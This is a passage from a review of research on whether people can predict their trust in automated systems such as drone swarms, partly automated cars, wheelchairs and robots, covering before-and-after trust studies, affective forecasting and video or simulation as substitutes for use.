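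A pilot's own past reactions seem the most promising guide. If she distrusted automatic landing for a month and then stopped thinking about it, she might expect the same to happen with a drone swarm. But striking memories can displace typical ones. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that people who predict how they will feel at the dentist draw more on having had a cavity treated than on routine cleanings. A pilot may likewise remember the afternoon her drone crashed into a lake and forget two hundred uneventful flights.

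### Faith, dependability and predictability

The beliefs that support trust may also change with use, so a pilot may trust a swarm for one reason at first and another later. The best-known evidence for this comes from a simulated dairy.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed in 1985 that trust within couples grows in a set order. Each partner first finds the other's behaviour predictable, then comes to regard the other as a dependable person, and finally has faith that the other will be caring in circumstances they have never faced. Muir applied this idea to machines and expected trust in them to grow in the same order. In her version, predictability is the consistency of a machine's actions, dependability is how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with situations it has not yet been seen to handle.

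In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested this by having people run a simulated milk pasteurising plant. Operators could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust after each session. Their overall trust depended most on their faith in the automation at first, later on its dependability, and last on its predictability, which is the reverse of the order proposed for couples.

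According to Lee and See, operators often know what a machine is for before they have seen it work. Human partners usually get to know each other gradually, whereas an operator may have to decide on the first morning whether to let the machine control a pump.

The finding has not held up well. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. Dependability best predicted overall trust at every stage. The table shows the share of variation in overall trust, from 0 to 1, that each belief accounted for by itself.

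| When the students gave their ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After running a plant without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Each row adds up to more than 1 because the beliefs overlap. A student who found the pump dependable usually found it predictable too, so it is hard to say which belief mattered more. The test statistics also imply that each row is based on only nine students. But Lee found similar results in a driving simulator and in another dairy experiment with engineering students, where dependability ranked first at most stages. Faith ranked first only when those students understood how all parts of the plant worked.

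The later students left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. The students may also have doubted that they could run the plant by hand, or cultural differences may have led them to act differently from the original operators.

Neither experiment shows what hypothetical trust consists of, because even the earliest ratings in this comparison came after people had worked with the plant. But if a pilot trusts a swarm today out of faith in its makers and will later judge it by its flights, she can forecast her later trust only by predicting how those flights will go.

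### Expecting too much of an unknown AI

People who know nothing about a particular AI's record may judge it by what they expect of AI in general. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) studied this with transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was truthful in each. They then saw an AI's guess for each and could keep their own or switch.

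The researchers built three AI advisors by selecting right and wrong guesses that the language model GPT-4 had made. The poor advisor was right on 20% of transcripts, the middling one on 40% and the good one on 60%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only some participants learned their advisor's accuracy.

People who were not told the poor advisor's accuracy relied on it too much, and identified the truthful contestant significantly less often than they had by themselves. Those who were told that it was right only 20% of the time relied on it less and avoided this drop in accuracy. With the middling advisor, people who did not know its accuracy did slightly worse than by themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. The good advisor helped people about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy.

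Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was. People overestimated the accuracy of the poor and middling advisors, and the researchers attribute the excessive reliance entirely to this overestimation. Estimates for the good advisor were about right. A person who saw only five guesses, without being told which were right, could hardly tell the three advisors apart, so the same general expectation could be about right for one and far too high for another. Whether a pilot's hypothetical trust in a swarm is well calibrated may likewise depend largely on which swarm she gets.

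An advisor that was right 60% of the time met these participants' expectations, so they do not seem to have expected perfection. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent evidence contradicts earlier research, which suggested that people expect automation to be almost faultless and so lose trust sharply when it makes a mistake. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone starts with too much trust, or to subtract a fixed amount from every pilot's rating.

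### Predicting one's own feelings

Even a pilot who judges a machine correctly could mispredict how she will react to it. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. According to Gilbert and Wilson, people imagine the event, have a small emotional reaction to what they imagine, and use that reaction to predict how they will feel. A pilot in an office might picture a drone dropping out of the swarm, feel alarmed, and conclude that she would stop trusting the swarm. She may not have pictured the other seven drones or the uneventful hour that followed.

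The most studied error is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strong future feelings will be and how long they will last. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) gives the examples of runners who overestimate how nervous a race will make them and voters who overestimate how bad they will feel if their candidate loses.

Loisel-Fleuriot and colleagues looked for this bias in a laboratory. Thirty adults read and heard short descriptions of 45 scenes, such as a beach with turquoise water. A third of the scenes were pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. Participants had 15 seconds to imagine being in each scene, then rated on nine-point scales how pleasant and how arousing it would be. After a break of a few minutes, they watched a 20-second video of each scene in a virtual-reality headset and rated how they actually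 felt.

They expected the pleasant scenes to be more pleasant than they turned out to be, the unpleasant ones more unpleasant, and both kinds more arousing. Their forecasts for neutral scenes were about right on average. Their predictions also correlated significantly with their later ratings, which fits the earlier point that people can be wrong about the level of their feelings but right about the ordering.

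Physical measurements partly supported Gilbert and Wilson's account. When people imagined scenes they expected to be more arousing, their skin's electrical conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, also tended to change more (a correlation of 0.32). Heart rate rose more for pleasant scenes during the videos, but it showed no such relationship with how pleasant people predicted a scene would be.

The participants did not know when they made their forecasts that they would later see the scenes through a headset. Someone who predicts that spiders will be horrible but feels only mild unease at a video of them may still have been right about real spiders. Some of the apparent overestimation could therefore arise because the videos were milder than the real experiences. A swarm experiment would have a similar problem if pilots forecast how much they would trust the swarm in a real rescue and then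 used a simulator where no lives were at risk.

Some other studies found that people overestimate their future feelings, some found that they underestimate them, and some found that they forecast them accurately. Patel and Urry suggest that the results may depend partly on whether researchers ask about particular emotions, such as fear, or about how pleasant or unpleasant people will feel overall. They found that studies published from 2019 to 2023 differed in which of these they asked about, but did not test whether this difference affected the size of the error.

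The same review shows that recent studies of particular emotions have concentrated on intense ones such as excitement and anger and almost entirely neglected quiet positive ones such as calm. Trust in a machine that works day after day probably feels more like calm than excitement. The evidence on affective forecasting may therefore apply better to how a pilot will feel when a drone crashes than to how she will feel after fifty ordinary flights. Unlike most emotions, trust is also partly a judgement about evidence, and the pilot will have more evidence after those flights whatever she feels.

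### From answers to actions

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would do in an imagined choice and what they do in a real one. They have mostly measured it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) combined results from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, although a few comparisons showed much larger gaps.

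Pilots may overstate or understate how much they would rely on a swarm, so it would be wrong to conclude that they overstate it by about a third. People may promise too much money because making the promise doesn't require them to pay. A pilot likewise risks nothing by saying that she would let the swarm search alone, or by saying that she would check every all-clear herself. On the hillside, checking means sending tired people into a wood at night, so she may end up relying on the swarm more than she said she would.

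Even when the choice is real, people still don't always do what they intended. Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they later did. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

A correlation between intention and behaviour does not establish that changing a person's intention would change their behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people typically differ), but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If the same held for swarms, a briefing that made pilots much more willing to rely on the swarm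 would have only about half as large an effect on what they did with it. It may well not hold, because much of this research concerns habits such as exercise, which people choose for themselves, whereas a rescue service can order its pilots to use a swarm.

People can also carry out an intention more easily than they can accurately predict their future trust. A pilot who decides tonight to launch a swarm tomorrow can make that happen, but she can't choose how much she will trust it in three months, because that depends on what the swarm does.

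### Direct tests of trust forecasts

Several studies have come close, but we found no clear example of an experiment that checks people's trust forecasts after they have used the machine. One may well exist, since research on trust is spread across so many fields.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Moore and Minson found that people generally followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They also asked researchers to predict the result, and the researchers predicted the opposite. The researchers were predicting other people's reliance, but a person predicting her own may know things about herself that a researcher does not, or may share the researchers' mistaken belief that people dislike algorithms and apply it to herself.

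Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared people's stated preferences with their behaviour, and found that saying they preferred human advice did not predict whether they would use it. This is closer to a test of whether people can predict their own behaviour, because both measurements came from the same people. But stating a preference is different from predicting behaviour, since someone may prefer a human adviser and still know that she will follow the algorithm if its advice looks better.

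Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* forecast how accurate the AI would be, and those in the lie-detection experiment also reported what they expected of the machine. Neither result shows whether people know how their own trust will change when the machine surprises them. For example, a pilot might expect the swarm to find 90% of missing walkers, discover that it finds 70%, and still trust it more than she had predicted because it always shows her which ground it hasn't covered.

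### When experience might help

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and members of the public, and experienced pilots might do better. They have seen more machines, and they may remember how their trust changed with each one. Loisel-Fleuriot and colleagues found some support for the idea that experience helps. The more often people met a kind of scene in everyday life, the less they overestimated how arousing it would be. But neutral scenes were also the most common, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked at the pleasant and unpleasant scenes separately.

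Logg and colleagues found that people who regularly made forecasts for work paid less attention to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. These professionals misjudged the algorithm, but they could still have predicted correctly that they would discount its advice. Settled habits may make an expert's reliance easy to predict even when that reliance is badly calibrated.

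An experienced pilot's prediction of how much she will trust a new drone is most credible when her job stays the same. If her team replaces its drone with a newer model from the same maker, she will do the same work and meet similar faults, and she can remember the last replacement. She might recall that she checked every automatic landing for three weeks and then stopped. She could then reasonably predict that she will take about three weeks again, and that prediction is better grounded than a rating from 1 to 7 that she makes up on the spot.

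An operator new to drone swarms can draw on past experience for only part of the job. She has probably dealt with a flat battery and a lost link, but she has never had to decide whether to keep trusting seven drones after the eighth has flown into a cliff.

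## Trust measured in the same people before and after use

Researchers have measured people's trust in cars, wheelchairs and robots before and after use, much as a rescue service could ask its operators how far they trust a new drone swarm when it arrives and again a month later. These studies are the closest large body of evidence on whether people can accurately say how much they would trust a system they have not used. They do not quite test forecasts of trust, because participants first rate their present trust rather than predict their later trust, and researchers usually publish the average change without the correlation between people's first and last ratings.

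### Cars that steer and brake by themselves

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) followed 106 employees of the Dutch ministry of infrastructure who had never been in a partly automated car. Such a car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the car to handle each of 12 situations without their taking over. They did this before the session, straight after it and two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings for six of the situations and for all 12 together.

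| Situation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| A curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| The lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| All 12 situations | 3.29 | 3.10 | 3.02 |

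Immediately after the drive, trust was significantly higher in two situations and lower in five. A single overall rating would have shown little change, because these increases and decreases nearly cancel out. But the drivers distinguished more sharply between situations than before. The gap between the one they trusted most and the one they trusted least grew from 2.20 to 2.77 points, an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution.

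Most of the changes brought trust closer to what the cars could do. All the cars could keep their lane and brake behind another vehicle. None could cope with a lane that ended or recognise a deer, and they sometimes strayed out of tight curves, as most of the drivers found out. Before the session, people overtrusted the cars in several situations and slightly undertrusted them in the easiest ones. Afterwards they still gave the cars 2.20 for the deer, although the lowest possible rating would have been correct. It is less clear whether the fall in trust for night driving was an improvement, because nobody drove in the dark and Walker and colleagues give no figures on how well the cars manage it.

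Nobody met a deer or drove through heavy rain either, yet trust in the cars fell for both situations. The drivers may have worked out the cars' limits from what they did see. But the event began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained the car's functions during each drive. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the talk, the expert and the driving. A comparison group that heard the talk but stayed out of the cars would have helped isolate the talk's effect. If the talk caused most of the fall in trust, a rescue service could use a similar one to correct some of its operators' overtrust before anyone flew the swarm.

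### One session in a wheelchair

In *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 able-bodied people in their twenties rode an autonomous wheelchair along a corridor, trying five braking settings and five speeds. They rated the wheelchair on 7-point scales at the start and end of the session. On average, their belief that it was reliable rose by 0.75 points, their belief that it would get them somewhere safely by 0.45, and their willingness to use it by 0.90.

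The riders rated the top speed of 7 km/h only 1.90 out of 7 for safety, but they may have judged the wheelchair as a whole by the settings they would choose for themselves. The corridor was also straight and indoors, so they saw little of what could go wrong on a crowded pavement.

The confidence intervals that Jeong and colleagues report make it possible to work out how much individual changes varied. For reliability, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.18. With 20 people, this implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.91, which is larger than the average change. If the ratings were equally spread before and after the rides, with a standard deviation of s, the correlation between them is

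r = 1 − 0.91² / (2s²)

The correlation would be only 0.15 with a spread of 0.7 points, 0.59 with a spread of 1 point, and 0.75 with a spread of 1.3 points. So the riders who began with the most trust may have ended with the most, or riders' first ratings may have been almost unrelated to their last. Anyone with the raw data could quickly check which is true, and Walker and colleagues have put theirs online.

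### Trust that rose until something failed

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat, then watched a video of the result. The robot fed the cat reliably for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and 64 of the 110 cats died because their owners had not checked on them.

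Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, studied a light bar in a driverless car's windscreen that signals to pedestrians when the car will give way. Thirty-six people watched videos of the car approaching them in a car park. The lights matched what the car did in all of the first 18 trials but contradicted it in six of the next 18.

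Researchers at Ulm University put 31 people in a simulator of a car that drives itself on the motorway. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned once, halfway through the drive, and stopped safely at the roadside. The table shows average trust in the three studies, and its Ulm figures include only those 16 people.

| System | Scale | Before use | After it had worked | After it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
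| Pet-feeding robot (Ullrich and colleagues) | 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Lights for pedestrians (Hensch and colleagues) | 1 to 7 | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Self-driving car in a simulator (Ulm) | 1 to 7 | 4.58 | 5.69 | 5.06 |

All three groups trusted the machine more after it had worked and less after it had failed. But trust in the feeding robot and the lights ended up lower than before use, while trust in the simulated car stayed higher. This may be partly because some failures were more serious than others. The robot killed the cat, and the lights were wrong in a third of the final trials, but the car failed once and harmed nobody. Its drivers had also experienced a similar malfunction during practice.

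The Ulm researchers kept asking for ratings after the malfunction. Trust was back at 5.74 after the car next overtook another vehicle, and it reached 5.99 after two more overtaking manoeuvres. Ullrich and colleagues and Hensch and colleagues stopped measuring trust soon after the failures, so their studies can't show whether trust in the robot or the lights would have recovered.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants took five simulated drives through a city in a partly automated car over 9 to 13 days. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 before and after each drive. Average trust rose during the early drives and fell slightly between them. By the fourth drive, participants set off with clearly more trust than they had on the first day. Late in the fifth drive, the car headed for a construction barrier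 without braking or giving any warning, and three participants hit it. Average trust fell after that drive.

For 23 of the participants, the car also announced five times per drive that it had reached a limit and handed back control. This group trusted the car less than the others, averaging 3.21 against 3.54. Nkusi and colleagues credit the announced limits with restraining trust. But they ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, and the groups' trust already differed by 0.74 standard deviations before the first drive, so at least part of the difference existed before anyone had met a limit.

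Initial trust ratings also depend on what people have just seen. Before the imaginary safari, some participants watched a video of the robot preparing food correctly and others watched it fail. The first group rated their trust at 6.5 and the second at 3.5. After a week of successful feeding, the ratings were 7.6 and 6.8. Trust had risen by 1.1 points in the first group and 3.3 in the second, although both had watched the same robot do the same work. The short video therefore affected whether the initial ratings looked nearly right or far too low. It also had a small lasting effect, with the groups still 0.9 points apart after three weeks.

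### A robot that people trusted more after its errors

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) found an exception in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*. They asked 42 people to guess which of six coloured squares an industrial robot arm was about to reach for. For 28 of them, a screen on the robot showed eyes or arrows as cues to the target square. The cues were always correct in the first block of trials, wrong twice in the second, and always correct in the third. Trust, rated from 1 to 5, fell after the first block and rose after the second and third.

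The errors are very unlikely to have caused the rise, because only 9 of the 28 people noticed them, and trust followed much the same course among the other 14, whose blank screen never misled them. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suspect that people lost trust while the arm's movements looked wrong and regained it as they got used to them. The arm's joints sometimes kept it from moving in a straight line, and 11 participants took this for a fault. One suggested that the robot was faking a move towards the wrong square. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it, but it fits what the participants said.

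If it is right, predicting trust requires knowing which errors people notice and what they mistake for errors, as well as the machine's error rate. For example, an operator who expects drones to fly in straight lines may think one is broken when it swerves to avoid a gust. She may also not notice a real failure, such as the swarm leaving a strip of hillside unsearched.

### Disposition, expectations and warnings

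In a 2008 experiment with an automated weapons detector, Merritt and Ilgen asked 255 students the same six questions about trust at different times. They concluded that early answers reflected the students' disposition to trust, while later ones reflected their history with the detector, so the questions measured two different things. This seems to complicate the expectation that people's starting attitude matters less and less as they see what a machine does.

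According to Hoff and Bashir's review, students with a greater propensity to trust machines trusted the detector more than others did after using it if it had performed well, and less if it had performed badly. A pilot who trusts machines easily might therefore end up trusting a good swarm more than her colleagues do, and a bad one less. The correlation between pilots' first and last trust ratings could then be positive in a trial of a good swarm and negative in a trial of a bad one, even with the same pilots.

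People who expect a lot of a machine may react more strongly to its mistakes. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), participants used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. They thought well of the aid before using it. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. That explanation raised trust even when trust was unwarranted. People do not always expect automation to be almost perfect, so trust may not fall as steeply with every machine.

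The Ulm researchers tested the effect of advance information in a second simulator experiment, with 47 people. Before the main drive, some of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, and practised a malfunction in which the car stopped at the roadside. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without this preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had it. Knowing about the possible malfunction had not significantly lowered their initial trust.

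This is encouraging, but the two groups had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers tested the fall in trust within each group but did not test whether one fall was larger than the other. The prepared group had both the explanation and the practice, so either could have caused the difference. A smaller fall is also not always better. If glare regularly blinds a swarm's cameras, an operator who dismisses each missed walker because she has been told about glare trusts the swarm too much.

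### Trust after weeks without use

A mountain-rescue team might use its swarm once a month, so it matters whether trust lasts between callouts. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated partly automated car in two sessions a week apart. Whether people's trust rose or fell during the first session, the change tended to partly reverse over the following week. The change during the session and the change over the week correlated at −0.57. Hunter and colleagues suggest that people forget part of the trust or distrust they have gained.

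Chance alone could produce almost the same figure. If A is a person's rating near the start of the first session, B the rating at its end, and C the rating a week later, then the change during the session is B − A and the change over the week is C − B. When someone happens to give too high a rating at the end of the session, the first change comes out too large and the second too small.

Suppose that nobody's trust really changes and that each rating contains an independent random error with the same variance, v. Each change in rating is the difference between two errors, so its variance is 2v. The two changes share only the error in B, which is added in the first and subtracted in the second, so their covariance is −v. Their correlation is therefore −v / 2v, or −0.5, which is well within the 95% confidence interval that Hunter and colleagues report, from −0.79 to −0.23.

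Counting the people whose trust reversed gives a similar result. Of the 24 people whose trust changed in the first session, 18 reversed over the following week. Chance would predict 16, because if the three ratings differed only by chance, B would be the highest or the lowest for two people in three, and their trust would seem to reverse. Some forgetting may still have taken place. Researchers could test this by asking for two ratings at the end of the first session, then using one to calculate the change during the session and the other to calculate the change over the following week.

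Two weeks after their drive, Walker and colleagues' participants had kept most of their new opinions. Trust in lane keeping had returned about halfway to its initial level, but trust in curves had fallen further. Trust in the car's ability to follow a motorcycle had hardly changed straight after the drive, and was significantly lower only at the two-week rating. Forgetting doesn't easily explain this delayed drop. The participants may have thought more about the drive, or read about such cars in the meantime.

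Hunter and colleagues also describe a study by Hartwich and colleagues, who measured trust after simulated drives in an automated car and again eight weeks later, just before the same people rode in a real one. They found no significant difference between the two measurements. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their trust levelled off after about the fifth drive. These results suggest that trust can last for weeks once it has settled. But the cars in Hartwich and colleagues' study never failed, and a small study can easily miss a modest change.

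### What else can move the second rating

Answering a questionnaire can change how a person answers it the next time. People may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which hides a real change, or guess that the researchers hope for an increase and report one. The questions can also direct their attention, so someone who has just rated how well a car would cope with a deer will listen more carefully when an expert later mentions animals. The meaning of the scale can shift too. A driver who gives her first automated car a 4 may lower her rating to 3 after learning how good such cars can be, although she trusts the car as much as before.

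Neither the Dutch driving study nor the wheelchair study had a control group that answered twice without using the machine. A four-group design that the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 can separate the effect of answering the first questionnaire from the effect of using the machine. The groups cover every combination of answering or skipping that questionnaire and using or not using the machine.

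The following invented ratings show how this would work for a swarm.

| Group | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, flies, answers again | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Answers twice without flying | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Flies, then answers | none | 4.9 |
| Answers once, at the end, without flying | none | 4.0 |

Flying the swarm raised trust ratings by 0.9 points, based on the difference between the third and fourth groups, neither of which saw the first questionnaire. Answering that questionnaire raised the last ratings by 0.3 points, based on the difference between the second and fourth groups, neither of which flew. Researchers who studied only the first group would attribute the whole 1.2-point rise to the swarm.

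People who drop out can distort the result too. Walker and colleagues excluded 60 people who did not complete all three questionnaires. If the drivers who disliked the cars were less willing to answer a third time, the average for those who remained would be too favourable.

Most participants also used the machine for only about 20 minutes to a few hours in total, which leaves little time for rare failures. If a swarm has a serious fault once in every 100 hours of flight, a two-hour trial has only about a 2% chance of including one. Operators would almost always see the swarm work, and their trust would probably rise. Researchers who want to study failures therefore have to stage them, so they also decide how often the machine fails and how soon afterwards they ask about trust.

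### Whether first ratings err in one direction

Whether trust appears to rise or fall with use can depend on when researchers measure it. In Ullrich and colleagues' study of an imaginary four-week safari, participants' trust was 2.8 points above their first ratings after three weeks, but 1.6 points below them after four.

Average trust usually rises when a machine works and people notice nothing wrong, as it did with the wheelchair, the feeding robot, the pedestrian lights and the simulated cars. It usually falls when people see a failure, sometimes to below its starting level. With the cars on Dutch roads, trust rose in some situations and fell in others. Hypothetical trust can therefore be higher or lower than trust after use. The difference depends on what the machine does after the first rating, what people notice, what they expected and when researchers take the last rating.

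Even so, a cat owner who rates the robot at 5 today may know that she would rate it 8 after three good weeks and 3 if it failed to feed her cat. The researchers could have asked her for both forecasts and later checked the one that applied. Similarly, a pilot could forecast her trust in a swarm that finds nine walkers in ten and in one that finds six in ten. Comparing the relevant forecast with her later rating would show whether she can predict her own reactions, even if she doesn't know in advance which swarm she will get.

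## Whether descriptions, video and simulation can stand in for use

Checking a pilot's forecasts would be much easier without a real swarm. Many of the experiments on trust before and after use had already substituted videos or a driving simulator for the real machine. A substitute is good enough for checking forecasts if people who have experienced only the substitute answer and act much like people who have used the real machine.

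### From a written description to a physical trial

The table lists the usual substitutes for flying a swarm on a real rescue, starting with the one furthest from it.

| Substitute | What it adds | What the pilot still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | The swarm's purpose and functions, and perhaps its test results | Any sight of it at work |
| Video | How it moves and behaves, in scenes that somebody chose | Any influence on what happens |
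| Watching a colleague fly it | Unedited events, and a person to question | Control, and responsibility for the result |
| Simulation on a screen | Control, and feedback on her own decisions | The feeling of being there |
| Virtual reality | Surroundings that respond as she turns and moves | Real consequences |
| Physical trial | The real machine in a real place | A missing walker whose life depends on it |

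Control matters because it lets people see the results of their trust. In a simulator, a pilot who ignores a stray drone sees the search fail, and one who takes over too early sees it slow down. A video viewer's trust doesn't affect the search. Having something to lose matters because it is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. Researchers can add it to almost any substitute for use by paying people less when they choose badly.

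A substitute that is closer to use does not always provide more information about the machine. A pilot will learn far more about a drone swarm's rare faults from a page of results covering 5,000 hours of flight than from an afternoon with the swarm, but much less about how she would react to a fault.

### Judging office software from a videotape

Before finishing a program, software developers want to know whether people will use it. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, tested whether a videotape could replace hands-on use for this purpose. A video can show a program that does not exist yet, but Davis warned that it can hide flaws that a user would run into.

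Forty business students rated two graphics programs. Pendraw let people draw with a pen on a tablet, and Chartmaster guided them through menus to make charts from numbers. Twenty students rated both programs after watching videos and again after using them. The other 20 used the programs without watching the videos first. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlations compare the first 20 students' ratings before and after use.

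| | Pendraw, video | Pendraw, used | Chartmaster, video | Chartmaster, used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 5.93 | 4.79 | 5.57 | 6.42 | 0.11 |
| Usefulness | 4.15 | 3.78 | 5.04 | 5.43 | 0.68 |
| Expected own use | 4.05 | 3.73 | 5.20 | 5.56 | 0.63 |

Students rated Pendraw as slightly easier to use after watching the videos, but rated Chartmaster as much easier after using the programs. A manager who relied on the video ratings to pick the easier program would have bought the wrong one. The video ratings of usefulness put the programs in the same order as the ratings after use, but understated the gap.

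The correlation of 0.68 for usefulness may slightly overstate how well the video stood in for use. It pools ratings of both programs, so it would be positive even if the students had agreed only that Chartmaster was more useful and their ratings after the video had not predicted which of them would later find it most useful. Students could also have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent, but they would probably have done the same for ease of use, where the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated.

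The students did not realize how poor their ratings of ease were when they based them on video. Those who had only watched the programs rated their confidence in these judgements at 6.20, and those who had only used them rated theirs at 5.95, a difference that was not statistically significant. A pilot's confidence in her answer about a swarm she has not used may therefore be a poor guide to whether that answer has any basis.

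Expected own use is a forecast of the student's later behaviour. Davis compared forecasts made after the video with forecasts made after hands-on use and found that they roughly agreed. He did not show that either forecast was accurate.

Davis and Venkatesh (2004), in *Toward preprototype user acceptance testing of new information systems*, ran two field experiments in which prospective users judged systems they had read or heard about but never used. Judgements of usefulness were close to those people gave after hands-on use, and predicted how much people used the system up to six months after their workplace introduced it. Judgements of ease of use were stable and predictive only if people had used the system first.

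This is close to the third of the four tests, in which people's judgement of a system they haven't used predicts their later reliance on it. It is also good evidence that people can say something worthwhile about a system before they try it. But using a program is only loosely like relying on a machine, and neither project measured trust.

Whether the result applies to trust depends on whether trust is more like usefulness or ease of use, and it has something of both. Trust based on purpose resembles usefulness, because a pilot can learn from a description that the swarm is meant to find people at night, and she knows whether her team needs that. Her ability to follow what eight drones are doing while the radio is busy and the light is fading is closer to ease of use, and she probably has to sit at the controls to judge it.

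Her trust in the swarm's performance resembles neither usefulness nor ease of use. She cannot judge how often it misses people under trees from a list of its functions, or from a short flight in which nobody is lying under a tree. She needs a record of many searches with checked outcomes. For someone who supervises a swarm and must decide when to step in, trust seems closer to ease of use than to usefulness, because the decision depends on how well she can read the swarm at that moment. This is an argument by analogy, which an experiment like Davis's with a trust scale could test cheaply.

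Failures are also easier to notice in office software than in safety-critical systems. A student who makes a bad chart sees it on the screen and loses a few minutes. If a swarm wrongly reports that a wood is empty, the pilot may not learn of the mistake for days, if ever. Davis could judge the video against hands-on use because using a charting program reveals most of what matters about it. Using a swarm for the same length of time would provide a much weaker standard.

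### News reports and remote observation

Most people learn about self-driving cars from the media long before they ride in one. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues examined whether media reports change trust and whether experience then changes it again. They recruited 31 people and analysed the answers of the 28 who had never experienced highly automated driving. All were aged 21 to 28.

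After a briefing on what the cars could and could not do, participants answered a questionnaire. They then read two newspaper articles, watched a video, and answered it again. Next, they spent 45 minutes in a driving simulator, where the car drove itself on a motorway but handed back control five times because a broken-down vehicle blocked the lane. They had six seconds to react each time. After the drive, they answered the questionnaire a third time.

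Average trust went from about 4.9 out of 7 to 5.1 after the reports and stayed at 5.1 after the drive. Neither step changed trust significantly. People trusted the cars about as much after only reading about them as after driving one, but the articles and video may have had no effect, since trust had barely changed from the first questionnaire. The car also behaved as the briefing had said it would, which could be why five emergencies did not lower trust.

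Women's average trust rose from 4.45 to 4.95 over the three questionnaires, while men's began at 5.30 and ended at 5.29. The difference between women and men was statistically significant at first and after the reports, but not after the drive. With 14 people in each group, this pattern may be due to chance. Feldhütter and colleagues did not report whether the people who trusted the car most after the reports also trusted it most after driving.

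Participants expected to enjoy automated driving more after the reports, with average ratings rising from about 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5. The average fell to 2.5 after the drive, and several participants said in interviews that they had been bored. Usability ratings rose after the reports and again after the drive, so people seem to have learned something about handling the car from driving it that they had not learned from the articles and video. This fits Davis's finding about ease of use.

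The choice of footage can matter much more than it did in that study. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) randomly assigned people to watch half an hour of automated vehicles either driving well or making mistakes such as turning into traffic. They recruited 83 people, 75 of whom returned for a second session a week later. Before and after each video, they asked participants the same 18 questions about matters such as reliability and purpose, deliberately avoiding the word "trust".

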